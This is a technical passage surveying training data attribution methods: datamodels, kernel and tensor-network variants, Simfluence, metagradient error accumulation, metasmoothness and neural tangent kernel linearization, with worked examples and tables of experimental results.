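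The datamodels had been fitted only to halves of the training set, so predicting the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 images from the full set was a harder test. The researchers chose these images in several ways, including by datamodel coefficient and by influence score. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of satellite photographs, it was 0.94 for datamodels fitted to random subsets with 75% of the data. The largest groups were 128 times the size of the smallest, which probably makes the effects easier to rank.

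Saunshi and colleagues use harmonic analysis to work out what a linear fit leaves unexplained. For each set S of training examples, they define the function

φ_S = Π (sᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p)), with the product over the examples i in S.

Any target that depends only on the subset is a weighted sum of these functions. The sum has a constant, a term for each single example, a term for each pair, and so on. The functions are uncorrelated over random subsets, so the average squared target is

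B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + …,

where B_k is the total squared weight of the terms that involve k examples. The best linear fit captures the constant and the single-example terms exactly. Its mean squared error is therefore B₂ + B₃ + …, the weight of all the interactions. For random halves, the redundant pair has a variance of 3.69, of which 0.56 comes from the interaction, so a linear fit explains 85% of the variance. For the complementary pair, it explains 67%.

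This makes it possible to measure the unexplained part without fitting a datamodel. For each random subset, Saunshi and colleagues construct a second one by keeping each example's status with probability ρ and drawing it again otherwise. They train on both subsets and multiply the outcomes. The average product is

B₀ + ρB₁ + ρ²B₂ + ρ³B₃ + …,

so measuring it at several values of ρ and fitting a polynomial gives estimates of B₀ and B₁. Subtracting them from the average squared target leaves the error of the best linear fit. The number of training runs depends on the desired precision but not on the size of the training set.

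For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the unexplained part was less than 10% of the average squared margin. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because the average squared margin includes B₀, the square of the mean. If a margin has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and all the variance comes from interactions, the unexplained part is only about 1%, even though the linear terms explain none of the variance. This may partly explain why the fit looked best for examples that the networks classified confidently, rightly or wrongly, and worst for those near the decision boundary.

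Whether the effects of training examples add up also depends on the target being predicted. Suppose that ten training images support the correct label of a test image, and that the margin, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, is 12 times the share of those images present, minus 6. Removing any image then lowers the margin by exactly 1.2, but the effects on probability don't add up. With all ten images, the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.8%. Removing one lowers it by 0.6 percentage points, while removing five lowers it by 50 points. Saunshi and colleagues prove that for a target with a sharp threshold, a group's effect can exceed the sum of its members' effects by a factor that grows exponentially with group size.

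### Averages over seeds

A datamodel predicts the average outcome of the training procedure, not the behaviour of one finished model, because each subset gets its own training run with its own random seed. Seed noise is also one reason datamodels need so many runs. When each run trains on a random half of the data, it provides evidence about every training example at once, so the examples don't each need their own set of runs. Even so, detecting an effect as small as the one in the earlier example would take tens of thousands of runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

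### Polynomial and kernel datamodels

A polynomial datamodel adds a product sᵢsⱼ for each pair of examples, a product of three for each triple, and so on. These terms can represent any interaction, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. A dataset divided into 24 groups has 276 pairs, 2,024 triples and 134,596 sets of six. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs. Nonlinear datamodels are therefore more practical for a few dozen groups or tasks than for individual examples.

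Zhang and colleagues avoid listing the interactions by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two subsets are. Theirs is

k(s, s′) = exp(−γ · number of tasks on which s and s′ differ).

The prediction for a new subset is a weighted sum of its similarities to the observed subsets. This assumes that subsets with nearly the same contents lead to similar outcomes. The kernel can represent interactions of any degree, but it gives less weight to those that involve more tasks.

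Zhang and colleagues compared linear and kernel datamodels by their LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes:

| Setting | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Small transformer, quadratic modular arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, classifying sentiment from examples in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, coin-flip puzzles with examples in the prompt | 0.43 | 0.54 |
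| Reinforcement learning on ten robot tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel is better every time, but usually only slightly. Its largest gain, on addition, is uncertain because the kernel's score there had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. In the two Qwen3-8B settings, the datamodels predict the effect of examples in the prompt, so no parameters change.

To save computation, the method replaces the model's outputs with a linear approximation around the initial parameters and solves a much smaller regression problem for each subset it fits, instead of retraining the model. The approximation's average error was between 0.4% and 2.4%, depending on the setting. This reintroduces a local approximation, but one that is linear in the model's parameters rather than in the data weights, so the fitted function can still be nonlinear in the subset.

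### Tensor network datamodels

Heidari and colleagues assume that the interactions follow a pattern that a few simple products can describe, even if many groups interact at once. One version of their model is

Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼ sⱼ),

a sum of R products, each with one factor for every group. Multiplying out a single product gives a term for every possible combination of groups, but the product has only two adjustable numbers per group. With 24 groups and R = 4, the model has 192 numbers, while a table of all possible outcomes would have 16.8 million.

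This form suits the example from the first section, in which training succeeds only if it includes at least one group from each of two pairs. The outcome is

[1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)] · [1 − (1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)].

It expands into a polynomial with nine terms, one of which involves all four groups, but it can also be written as a sum of at most four products, each with one factor per group.

A second version, the tensor train, has two small matrices for each group, one for when the group is present and one for when it is absent. To make a prediction for a subset, it takes the matching matrix for each group and multiplies these matrices in a fixed order. This works best if groups that can replace each other are adjacent in that order.

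Heidari and colleagues tested both versions on a task with 24 groups of training data. A small transformer had to apply three operations in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Groups that taught the same operation were redundant, while groups that taught different ones were complementary. The researchers trained a new transformer on each subset, then compared how well the datamodels predicted the results for unseen subsets and the effect of removing every group that taught one of the operations.

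| Datamodel | Normalized squared error, 512 runs | Normalized squared error, 1,024 runs | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Pairs and triples, few nonzero terms | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

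Doubling the number of runs barely improves the linear datamodel, so most of its error comes from the interactions it can't represent. The tensor models are more accurate with 512 runs than any of the others are with 1,024. Predicting unseen subsets well doesn't guarantee good predictions for a deliberate removal. The polynomial with few nonzero terms has less than half the linear datamodel's error on unseen subsets, but more than twice its error for joint removal (last column).

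The researchers designed this task to have strong interactions, and the gains on other tasks are smaller. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in outcomes for new subsets, and a single tensor model explained 67%. Averaging several tensor models raised this to 73%, while adding terms for pairs to the linear datamodel didn't help. On a news classification task, the tensor train was slightly better than the other datamodels at estimating each group's contribution from 128 runs, but polynomial and kernel datamodels did better across the range of run counts tested.

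### Simfluence

All of these datamodels ignore the order of the data and predict only the outcome for a given subset. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, instead predict the target's loss after every training step. With one example per step, their rule is

loss after the step = Aᵢ × loss before the step + Bᵢ,

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are fitted numbers for the example i used in that step. Each target has its own set of these numbers. TracIn's idealized score corresponds to a simpler version with Aᵢ fixed at 1, in which an example always changes the loss by the same amount.

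Suppose the loss starts at 100 and each of two examples halves it, so A = 0.5 and B = 0 for both. The first step lowers the loss by 50 and the second by 25. If the order is reversed, the examples swap these contributions, but the final loss is still 25. The multiplier thus accounts for diminishing returns between redundant examples.

The order of training examples can also change the final loss. If example P halves the loss and example Q lowers it by 20, training on P and then Q takes the loss from 100 to 50 to 30, while training on Q and then P takes it from 100 to 80 to 40.

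The method estimates Aᵢ and Bᵢ by fitting a straight line to the losses before and after each step that used example i. This takes at least two such steps per example, and Guu and colleagues found 20 to 60 more than enough. They fine-tuned T0, a language model with three billion parameters, on two reasoning tasks, COPA and RTE, training only a small share of its parameters. Each run used 64 examples from a pool of 100. They fitted the simulator to 20 runs and tested it on 10 others.

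| Method | COPA, squared error | COPA, rank correlation | RTE, squared error | RTE, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| Simfluence, constants only | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Simfluence, multiples and constants | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

TracIn did worst, even though the researchers rescaled its predictions using the true losses. Simfluence was less accurate when they trained all the parameters of a different model, T5, and its rank correlations there were between 0.38 and 0.57.

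These correlations are not comparable with LDS, because they measure how well the simulator ranks test examples by final loss within a run, while LDS measures how well a method ranks training subsets. Simfluence starts from each test example's true initial loss and has separate parameters for each example, so it could score well by learning which test examples usually end up with a high loss.

The rule also assumes that the current loss is all one needs to know about the model's state to predict the next loss. In the toy model from the first section, the loss on the held-out example with value 8 is 32 both at θ = 0 and at θ = 16. A step on example B, which has value 4, moves θ halfway towards 4. It moves θ from 0 to 2, where the loss is 18, or from 16 to 10, where the loss is 2. No fitted numbers can produce both results from the same starting loss. The fitted numbers also stay the same throughout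 training, so they can't represent an example whose effect changes as the model learns.

Guu and colleagues suggested that simulators could also be useful for in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt, and for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues later applied kernel datamodels to both, but those datamodels ignore the order of the data and predict only final performance, not the losses during training.

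## How learning rate, run length and smoothness limit accuracy

Datamodels and simulators are fitted to many training runs. A first-order estimate needs only one, but its accuracy depends on how well a linear approximation describes the effect of a change over every later step. The propagation product tracks the gap between the recorded run and a replay without the example, assuming at each step that the gradient changes in proportion to the gap. This assumption is slightly wrong at each step, and the error carries over into the gap at the next step.

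### How small errors add up

Let eₜ be the true gap at step t minus the estimated gap. For SGD,

eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) eₜ − rₜ,

where rₜ is the learning rate times the part of the change in the gradient that the Hessian misses. The final error is the sum of these terms (with a minus sign), each multiplied by the factors I − ηH of all the steps after it. For a small gap, rₜ grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap makes the new error at that step four times as large.

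A model has one parameter, θ, and the loss ½hθ² + ⅓θ³. The recorded run stays at θ = 0, where the gradient is zero and the curvature is h. A replay starts at θ = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1, so the gap between the two runs is the replay's θ. Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1h and subtracts 0.1θ², where θ is the value before the step. The first-order estimate omits the 0.1θ² term. The table gives the true gap divided by the estimated one.

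| Curvature h | Factor per step | After 20 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.007 |

With positive curvature, the gap shrinks and the new errors shrink even faster, so the estimate stays about 1% too large however long the run is. With no curvature, the relative error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With negative curvature, the recorded run stays balanced on top of a ridge, while the replay moves down and settles at a minimum at θ = 1. The estimate does not account for this minimum and puts the gap at 138 after 100 steps.

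The learning rate sets the size of the gap that a dropped example leaves, and it also multiplies the error at every later step. In the case without curvature, cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore makes the relative error about a hundred times smaller after the same number of steps. If training then takes ten times as many steps to get equally far, the error is still ten times smaller.

### Three categories of error

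Deng and colleagues measured such errors in real networks, with the effect of single-occurrence removal as the ground truth. They sort the errors into three categories:

- Config-level errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. The minibatches, the order of the data and the learning rates can all come from the training log. The optimizer is harder, because existing formulas of this kind assume SGD.
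- Algorithm-level errors come from the approximations that make the calculation affordable, such as the first-order Taylor expansion.
- System-level errors come from rounding and from small random differences in how GPUs carry out the same calculation. They also affect the retrained models that serve as the ground truth, so no attribution method can remove them. In these experiments they were small.

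AdamW-influence, the correction for the optimizer, removes the example's gradient from the minibatch gradient and tracks the effect on the parameters and both of Adam's running averages. Like data value embedding, it needs one backward pass for all training examples and all targets. Tracking three quantities instead of one triples the memory and computation for that pass.

The method also saves computation by replacing each Hessian with a sum of products of gradients, as data value embedding does. For larger models, it saves more by using only a random subset of the parameters. It uses a subset because the random projections that suit SGD would mix parameters that Adam scales separately. For the language models, Deng and colleagues averaged the results over ten random subsets.

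The table shows rank correlations with the true effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network (MLP), handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
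| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The AdamW formula does better in every row. The largest relative gain is from 0.015 to 0.090, where both estimates are too inaccurate to be useful, but the gains for Llama and for the convolutional network at 10⁻⁴ are substantial. When Deng and colleagues instead trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula scored 0.707 and the AdamW formula 0.047. So the advantage comes from matching the formula to the optimizer used in training.

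### Learning rate and horizon in real networks

The estimates become much less accurate as the learning rate rises, which may partly reflect how much the models learned. The digit classifiers saw 4,992 images once in minibatches of 64, which is 78 steps. AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so at 10⁻⁵ a parameter could move by roughly 0.0008 over the whole run, and a network that has hardly changed is easy to linearize. Because the number of steps was fixed, a lower learning rate also meant less training. The experiment therefore does not show how accurate the estimates would be for two models that had learned equally much at different learning rates.

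The GPT-2 experiments give some evidence about how run length affects accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained for three epochs on 256-token passages in minibatches of 32, first with 512 passages (48 steps) and then with 1,024 (96 steps).

| Steps | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.672 | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| 96 | 0.327 | 0.471 | 0.785 |

Doubling the run length halved the correlation at the highest learning rate and made little difference at the lowest. One would expect this if the errors at each step are small at a low learning rate and accumulate quickly at a high one, although the longer run also had more varied data.

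The horizon also varies within a single run, because later examples have fewer training steps after them. Deng and colleagues ranked the examples within each minibatch used to train the digit classifiers, so that all the examples being ranked together had the same horizon. The rankings were more accurate towards the end of the run. For the last few steps, they were nearly perfect at all three learning rates compared, including 10⁻³, where the correlation over the whole run was very low.

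The researchers split the error of the SGD formula on the fully connected network into three parts. The AdamW formula removes the first part. The second comes from a wrong estimate of the final change in the parameters, and the third includes the curvature of the target and rounding. Nearly all of the error left after the AdamW correction came from the wrong estimate of the parameter change.

Deng and colleagues treat this as the error of the first-order expansion, but it also includes error from the approximate Hessians. Each step adds an error equal to the learning rate times the error in the Hessian times the gap. Like true linearization error, these errors grow with the learning rate and accumulate over the horizon, so we can't use the trends in the tables to separate the two.

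Linearization error should vanish as the learning rate goes to zero. But for a convolutional network trained with SGD, the SGD formula's correlation fell from 0.808 at a learning rate of 10⁻³ to about 0.6 at rates from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁶, which suggests that approximations other than linearization matter. For the fully connected network, the correlation rose to 0.97. The random selection of parameters for the convolutional network is a plausible reason for the difference.

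### An error estimate without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived a proxy for the error that needs no retraining. For parameter i, the new error at step t is roughly proportional to

ηₜ ( ‖d‖² / √vᵢ + [Hₜd]ᵢ² / vᵢ ),

where d is the estimated gap and vᵢ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. The first term appears because the curvature itself changes between the two runs, which also happens under SGD. The second is specific to Adam and similar optimizers, and comes from the squared gradients in the denominator of the update. Both terms grow with the square of the gap, as in the toy example.

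The proxy adds up these errors over the later steps without accounting for how the steps in between would shrink or enlarge them. It requires one Hessian-vector product per step in addition to quantities that AdamW-influence already computes. To test it, the researchers removed each of the 4,992 training images in turn and measured the true error in the final parameters. The proxy's rank correlation with this error was 0.83 to 0.89 for the two digit classifiers at learning rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴.

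The comparison pools examples from the whole run. For an early example, the proxy adds up more later steps and the true error also tends to be larger, so some of the correlation may only reflect when the example appeared in the run. The proxy indicates which estimates are worst but not how wrong they are, and it applies to error in the parameters, not in the target.

### Metasmoothness

An exact derivative can be useless for predicting the effect of removing an example, even in one dimension. If the target is f(w) = w + 0.01 sin(1000w), where w is the example's weight, then removing the example takes w from 1 to 0 and changes the target by −1, to within 0.01. But the derivative is 1 + 10 cos(1000w), which can be anything from −9 to 11 depending on the exact value of w, because it measures the slope of ripples far narrower than the change in w.

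Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often behaves like this. Their exact metagradients for standard image-classifier training were frequently infinite, and the finite ones did little to help improve the training setup. The infinite values can arise from the square root in Adam's update or from a long product of factors above 1. Sharp switches inside the network can cause ripples. For example, a max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several numbers, so a tiny shift in the parameters can change which number gets through.

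A metasmooth setup, whose derivative is stable under small changes, has no such ripples. The mathematical definition of metasmoothness compares the derivatives at the original setup and at every other setup, which nobody can compute. Engstrom and colleagues replace it with a test that takes three training runs:

1. Choose a direction in which to change the setup. Train once with the original setup, once with a small change in that direction, and once with twice the change, keeping all random choices fixed.
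2. For each parameter of the trained model, compare its movement from the first run to the second with its movement from the second to the third. Score +1 if both go the same way and −1 if they go opposite ways.
3. Average the scores, weighting each parameter by the distance between its values in the first and third runs.

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a model has three parameters, which take these values:

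| Parameter | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | +1 | 2.2 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.3 |
| c | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | +1 | 1.5 |

The metasmoothness is (2.2 − 0.3 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.85. The test never computes a metagradient, so numerical errors in computing one can't distort it. But the measure is coarse. It uses the size of each movement only in the weights, so a derivative that triples between runs can still get the maximum score. A parameter that moves away and returns to where it started has a weight of zero, even though its derivative has reversed.

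Engstrom and colleagues applied the test to many versions of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and the change to the setup was random noise on the pixels of 1,000 training images. Several design choices made training smoother:

- They made the network wider.
- They put batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread over the minibatch, before each nonlinear function instead of after it.
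- They scaled down the network's final outputs.

Batch size also affected smoothness. The most accurate versions were not always smooth, but the smoothest had nearly the best accuracy. In one experiment, a version with these changes and average pooling instead of max pooling classified 92.4% of test images correctly, compared with 92.8% for the corresponding standard version.

The score also predicted whether metagradients were useful. When the researchers used metagradients to change training images in order to raise the validation loss, this worked much better in the smoother setups. But they changed pixels, not data weights, so a high score does not guarantee accurate predictions about removing examples.

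Ilyas and Engstrom describe a simpler way to make training smooth, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. But the attribution then can't cover the data from those first steps.

### A language model's whole training run

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested exact metagradients on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 million and 152 million parameters and trained on a mixture of web text and four families of synthetic arithmetic:

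- Worked examples solved a problem with two operations step by step, in the same format as the test.
- Primitive facts were single calculations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- Verbal procedures described the steps in English.
- Code traces wrote them as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test consisted of 200 problems of the missing kind. Models trained without any arithmetic solved none of them, and the 152-million-parameter model eventually solved all 200. Each attribution score estimated how a block of 512 tokens affected the loss on the answers.

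The researchers first tried to differentiate through all 30,518 training steps of the 86-million-parameter model. The running metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step of the backward pass, and 44.7% of the blocks ended up with infinite or undefined scores.

A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% per step multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and growth of 0.5% by about 10⁶⁶. A value that starts at 1 exceeds this limit after about 22,200 steps at the lower rate and 17,800 at the higher one. Since the pass goes backwards, the affected blocks are those from the first 27% of training at the lower rate and the first 42% at the higher one, close to the reported 44.7%.

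64-bit numbers could hold 10⁶⁶, but the scores would still be meaningless. Taken literally, the largest finite score, 5.5 × 10³⁰, predicts that removing one block would change the loss by that amount, when a language model's loss is normally a single-digit number. As with the ridge in the toy example, the straight-line estimate extends far beyond any change in loss the model could produce.

Lee and colleagues then repeated the run exactly but clipped the running metagradient, scaling it down whenever it became too long. All the scores were now finite, but they predicted retraining poorly, with an LDS of 0.217 for one random seed and 0.168 for another. Each test used only 12 retrained models, so a rank correlation would have a standard error of about 0.3 if there were no relationship. The tests therefore rule out near-perfect prediction but not moderately good prediction. Clipping also shrinks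 the scores of all earlier blocks relative to later ones each time it acts, so some of the failure may be due to clipping rather than linearization.

Changing the training did not solve the problem either. A larger value of ε_root, the constant under Adam's square root, makes the derivative better behaved. But with values of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the model never learned the arithmetic, whereas in the reference run it solved 189 problems.

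### Short windows

Attribution over short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues took a checkpoint from the middle of training, trained it for a limited number of steps on new data, and differentiated through only those steps. They then removed random sets of blocks, 1% at a time, and retrained from the same checkpoint. For the 152-million-parameter model, each stretch had 100 steps of 512 blocks each, and each test used 48 retrained models and eight test problems.

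| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The value is lowest in the window where the skill was just beginning to appear. Curvature may be higher there, but one lower value among four windows from a single training run is not much evidence of that.

A score from one checkpoint could not replace the calculation through all the steps. The researchers computed the dot product of each block's gradient with the target's gradient at the start of the window. These scores had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 in the six windows where they were tried, although they plausibly put arithmetic among the helpful data and web text among the harmful. Metagradients scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same retrained models.

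Lee and colleagues tested a wider range of window lengths with the smaller model. At 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400 steps. Overflow can't explain the decline, because growth of 0.4% to 0.5% per step multiplies the metagradient by only five to seven over 400 steps. The derivative was finite and unclipped, but it no longer predicted the effect of removing data.

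A short window leaves out the effects of earlier training. In another experiment, two models of the smaller size learned arithmetic in identical phases of 800 steps, but one had previously trained on code and the other on web text. After the arithmetic phase, the model trained on code solved 130 test problems and the other solved 26. Windows within that phase had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but no score from such a window can explain this difference.

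### Blocks and families

Scores that were accurate for one run barely predicted the scores for another. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used identical blocks and differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between their block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and those between different random seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. The scores may still be correct, since a metagradient describes only its own run.

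The pattern across families was more stable. When the skill first appeared, worked examples and primitive facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the corpus. They were about equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so the result identifies families whose blocks had large effects in either direction rather than helpful families.

To test whether the model needed a family, the researchers deleted that family from the training data and retrained the model. Each deletion removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks. The researchers started from the checkpoint at which the model solved 17 problems and trained for eight epochs on the remaining blocks, with three seeds for each deletion.

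| Blocks deleted | Frequency in the most helpful 5%, relative to the corpus | Problems solved after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 143.7 |
| Web text (a quarter of it) | 0.16 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | 148 |

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order in both columns, but with only four items this would happen by chance one time in 24. The worked examples were the only family in the test's format, so without them the model may have known how to calculate but not how to answer. Deleting an arithmetic family also lowered arithmetic's share of the data from 50% to 42.9%, while deleting web text raised it to 57.1% and deleting random blocks left it about the same. The arithmetic families are comparable with each other, but comparisons with random deletion or web text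 are less reliable because arithmetic's share also differs.

The average score of each family was small and changed sign between windows, so summing the scores over all the worked examples would not have predicted the result in the first row, that deleting them stops the model from learning. The two experiments had different targets and training lengths, but the contrast also fits the pattern for redundant examples, where each example is replaceable but the whole group is not.

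### Why MAGIC's results look so much better

Ilyas and Engstrom's near-perfect results used the same kind of exact derivative as *MathaMAGICal*. These are the settings side by side:

| Experiment | Starting point | Steps | Examples per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Random | 600 | 1,000 images | 0.96 |
| Lee and colleagues, 152M windows | Checkpoint | 100 | 512 blocks | 0.86–0.99 |
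| Lee and colleagues, 86M windows | Checkpoint | 25 | 512 blocks | 0.97–0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues, 86M windows | Checkpoint | 100 | 256 blocks | 0.57–0.94 |
| Lee and colleagues, 86M window | Checkpoint | 400 | 256 blocks | −0.08 |
| Lee and colleagues, 86M whole run, clipped | Random | 30,518 | 64 blocks | 0.17–0.22 |

Run length has the most direct support as an explanation, since accuracy fell steadily when Lee and colleagues lengthened the windows at a fixed batch size. But the number of steps can't fully explain the errors. The language model became unpredictable within 400 steps, while the image classifier stayed predictable over 600, and Chen and colleagues found an LDS of 0.91 for a similar classifier over 2,000 steps.

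The starting point doesn't explain this either. The windows that failed began from a partly trained model, which is Ilyas and Engstrom's own method for achieving smoothness, while the image classifiers began from random parameters.

Smoothness could account for the difference. Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9 was two and a half times the standard width, multiplied its outputs by 0.04 and used a smooth substitute for max pooling. The arithmetic models had an ε_root of 10⁻⁶ in their windows, without which the scores were not finite, but Lee and colleagues did not apply the three-run test to these models. They also did not try the equivalent of a smoother architecture. It is therefore unknown whether such changes would extend the usable horizon of a language model.

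Batch size may also matter, because an example has less effect on a larger minibatch, and a smaller initial gap causes smaller errors later. The evidence does not clearly separate this effect from that of run length. In the smaller model, every window with 512 blocks per step lasted 25 steps. A window with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of only 0.08, but it had 200 steps if it covered the same amount of data as the others. At 100 steps, one window with 128 blocks per step scored 0.854, higher than the 0.570 of one with 256. A 100-step window with 512 blocks per step would have helped separate the two effects, but the researchers did not run one at this model size.

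Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, while Lee and colleagues held it constant within their windows. Results from different papers are still hard to reconcile. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ and got an LDS close to 1 when they removed 1% of the passages. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned it on similar text at 10⁻⁴, an eighth of that rate, and their estimates for single occurrences had correlations between 0.33 and 0.73. Removing one occurrence is a much smaller change than removing dozens of passages from every epoch, so linearization error should have been lower in Deng and colleagues' experiment. Their approximate Hessians and random selections of parameters are a more likely cause of the gap, though the two setups also differ in the optimizer's constants and possibly in batch size. Computing the exact derivative for one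 of Deng and colleagues' recorded runs would show how much of their error is due to linearization.

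## When a whole training run is nearly linear

If a network's outputs were linear in its parameters and its loss were the squared error, the propagation product would give the correct parameter gap after any number of training steps. Some networks come close to this for a whole training run.

### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output on an input x, such as its score for one class, and let θ₀ be the parameters at the start of training. The linearized network is the first-order expansion around θ₀:

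f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The linearized model is linear in θ but can be a complicated function of x. Training it on squared error is linear regression with the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) as the features of x.

Suppose gradient descent takes one step on an example z with label y and loss ½(f − y)². The parameters move by −η(f(z) − y)∇f(z), so the output on any input x changes by

−η k(x, z) (f(z) − y), where k(x, z) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(z; θ₀).

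The function k is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how strongly a step on one input changes the output on another. TracIn uses a similar dot product, but with gradients of the loss rather than of the output.

In the linearized network the kernel never changes, so one formula covers every step. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training examples, and let r₀ be the list of their initial errors, f(z) − y. Each full-batch step multiplies the errors by I − ηK. After t steps, the output on a held-out input x is

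fₜ(x) = f₀(x) − k_x K⁻¹ [I − (I − ηK)ᵗ] r₀,

where k_x lists the kernel values between x and the training examples. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive this solution. To find the effect of removing an example, one can delete its entries from K, k_x and r₀ and evaluate the formula again, without another training run.

A fixed kernel also rules out the exponential growth that negative curvature causes. For squared error, the Hessian of the linearized network is constant and has no negative eigenvalues, so the gap between two runs cannot grow if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. With a cross-entropy loss, the kernel is still fixed, but the closed form no longer holds because the size of each step depends nonlinearly on the current output.

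### Linear in the parameters, not in the data

Even in a linearized network, the effects of removing examples do not add up. Take two copies of an example with label 1 and data weights w_a and w_b, and a model whose output is its only parameter θ. Kernel regression with a penalty of strength σ minimizes ½W(θ − 1)² + ½σθ², where W = w_a + w_b. Then

θ = W / (W + σ), and
∂²θ/∂w_a∂w_b = −2σ / (W + σ)³.

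The second derivative is not zero, so the copies interact. With σ = 1, the output is 2/3 with both copies, 1/2 with one and 0 with neither. Removing both lowers the output four times as much as removing one.

The same thing happens during gradient descent. Without the penalty, and starting from θ = 0, the output after t steps is 1 − (1 − ηW)ᵗ. After one step this is ηW, and the two copies' effects add up exactly. After two steps it is 2ηW − η²W², which contains the product w_a·w_b, because the second step depends on an error that both copies have already changed. For η = 0.1:

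| Steps | Fall in output without one copy | First-order estimate | Fall in output without both | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.241 | 0.134 | 0.893 | 0.268 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 1 | almost 0 |

The model is exactly linear in its parameter, so all the errors in this table come from linearizing in the data weights. The leverage formulas for linear regression apply to any linearized network trained to the minimum of the squared error, with ∇f as the features.

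If a linearized network trains on squared error, one example at a time, and sees each example once, the derivative exactly predicts how removing any single example changes the output. This is because each data weight appears in only one step and every later step is linear in θ, so the final output is linear in each weight separately. The effects of removing groups still include interactions between examples.

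### Large width and suitable scaling

Wide networks can be nearly linear because no single parameter has to move far. Consider a small two-layer network with a fixed input and the output

f = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / √n,

whose parameters start at random values of around 1. Its kernel value k is the sum of all the squared parameters divided by n, which is about 2 at any width. With r = f − y, one gradient step changes the output by

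−ηkr + η²r²f/n.

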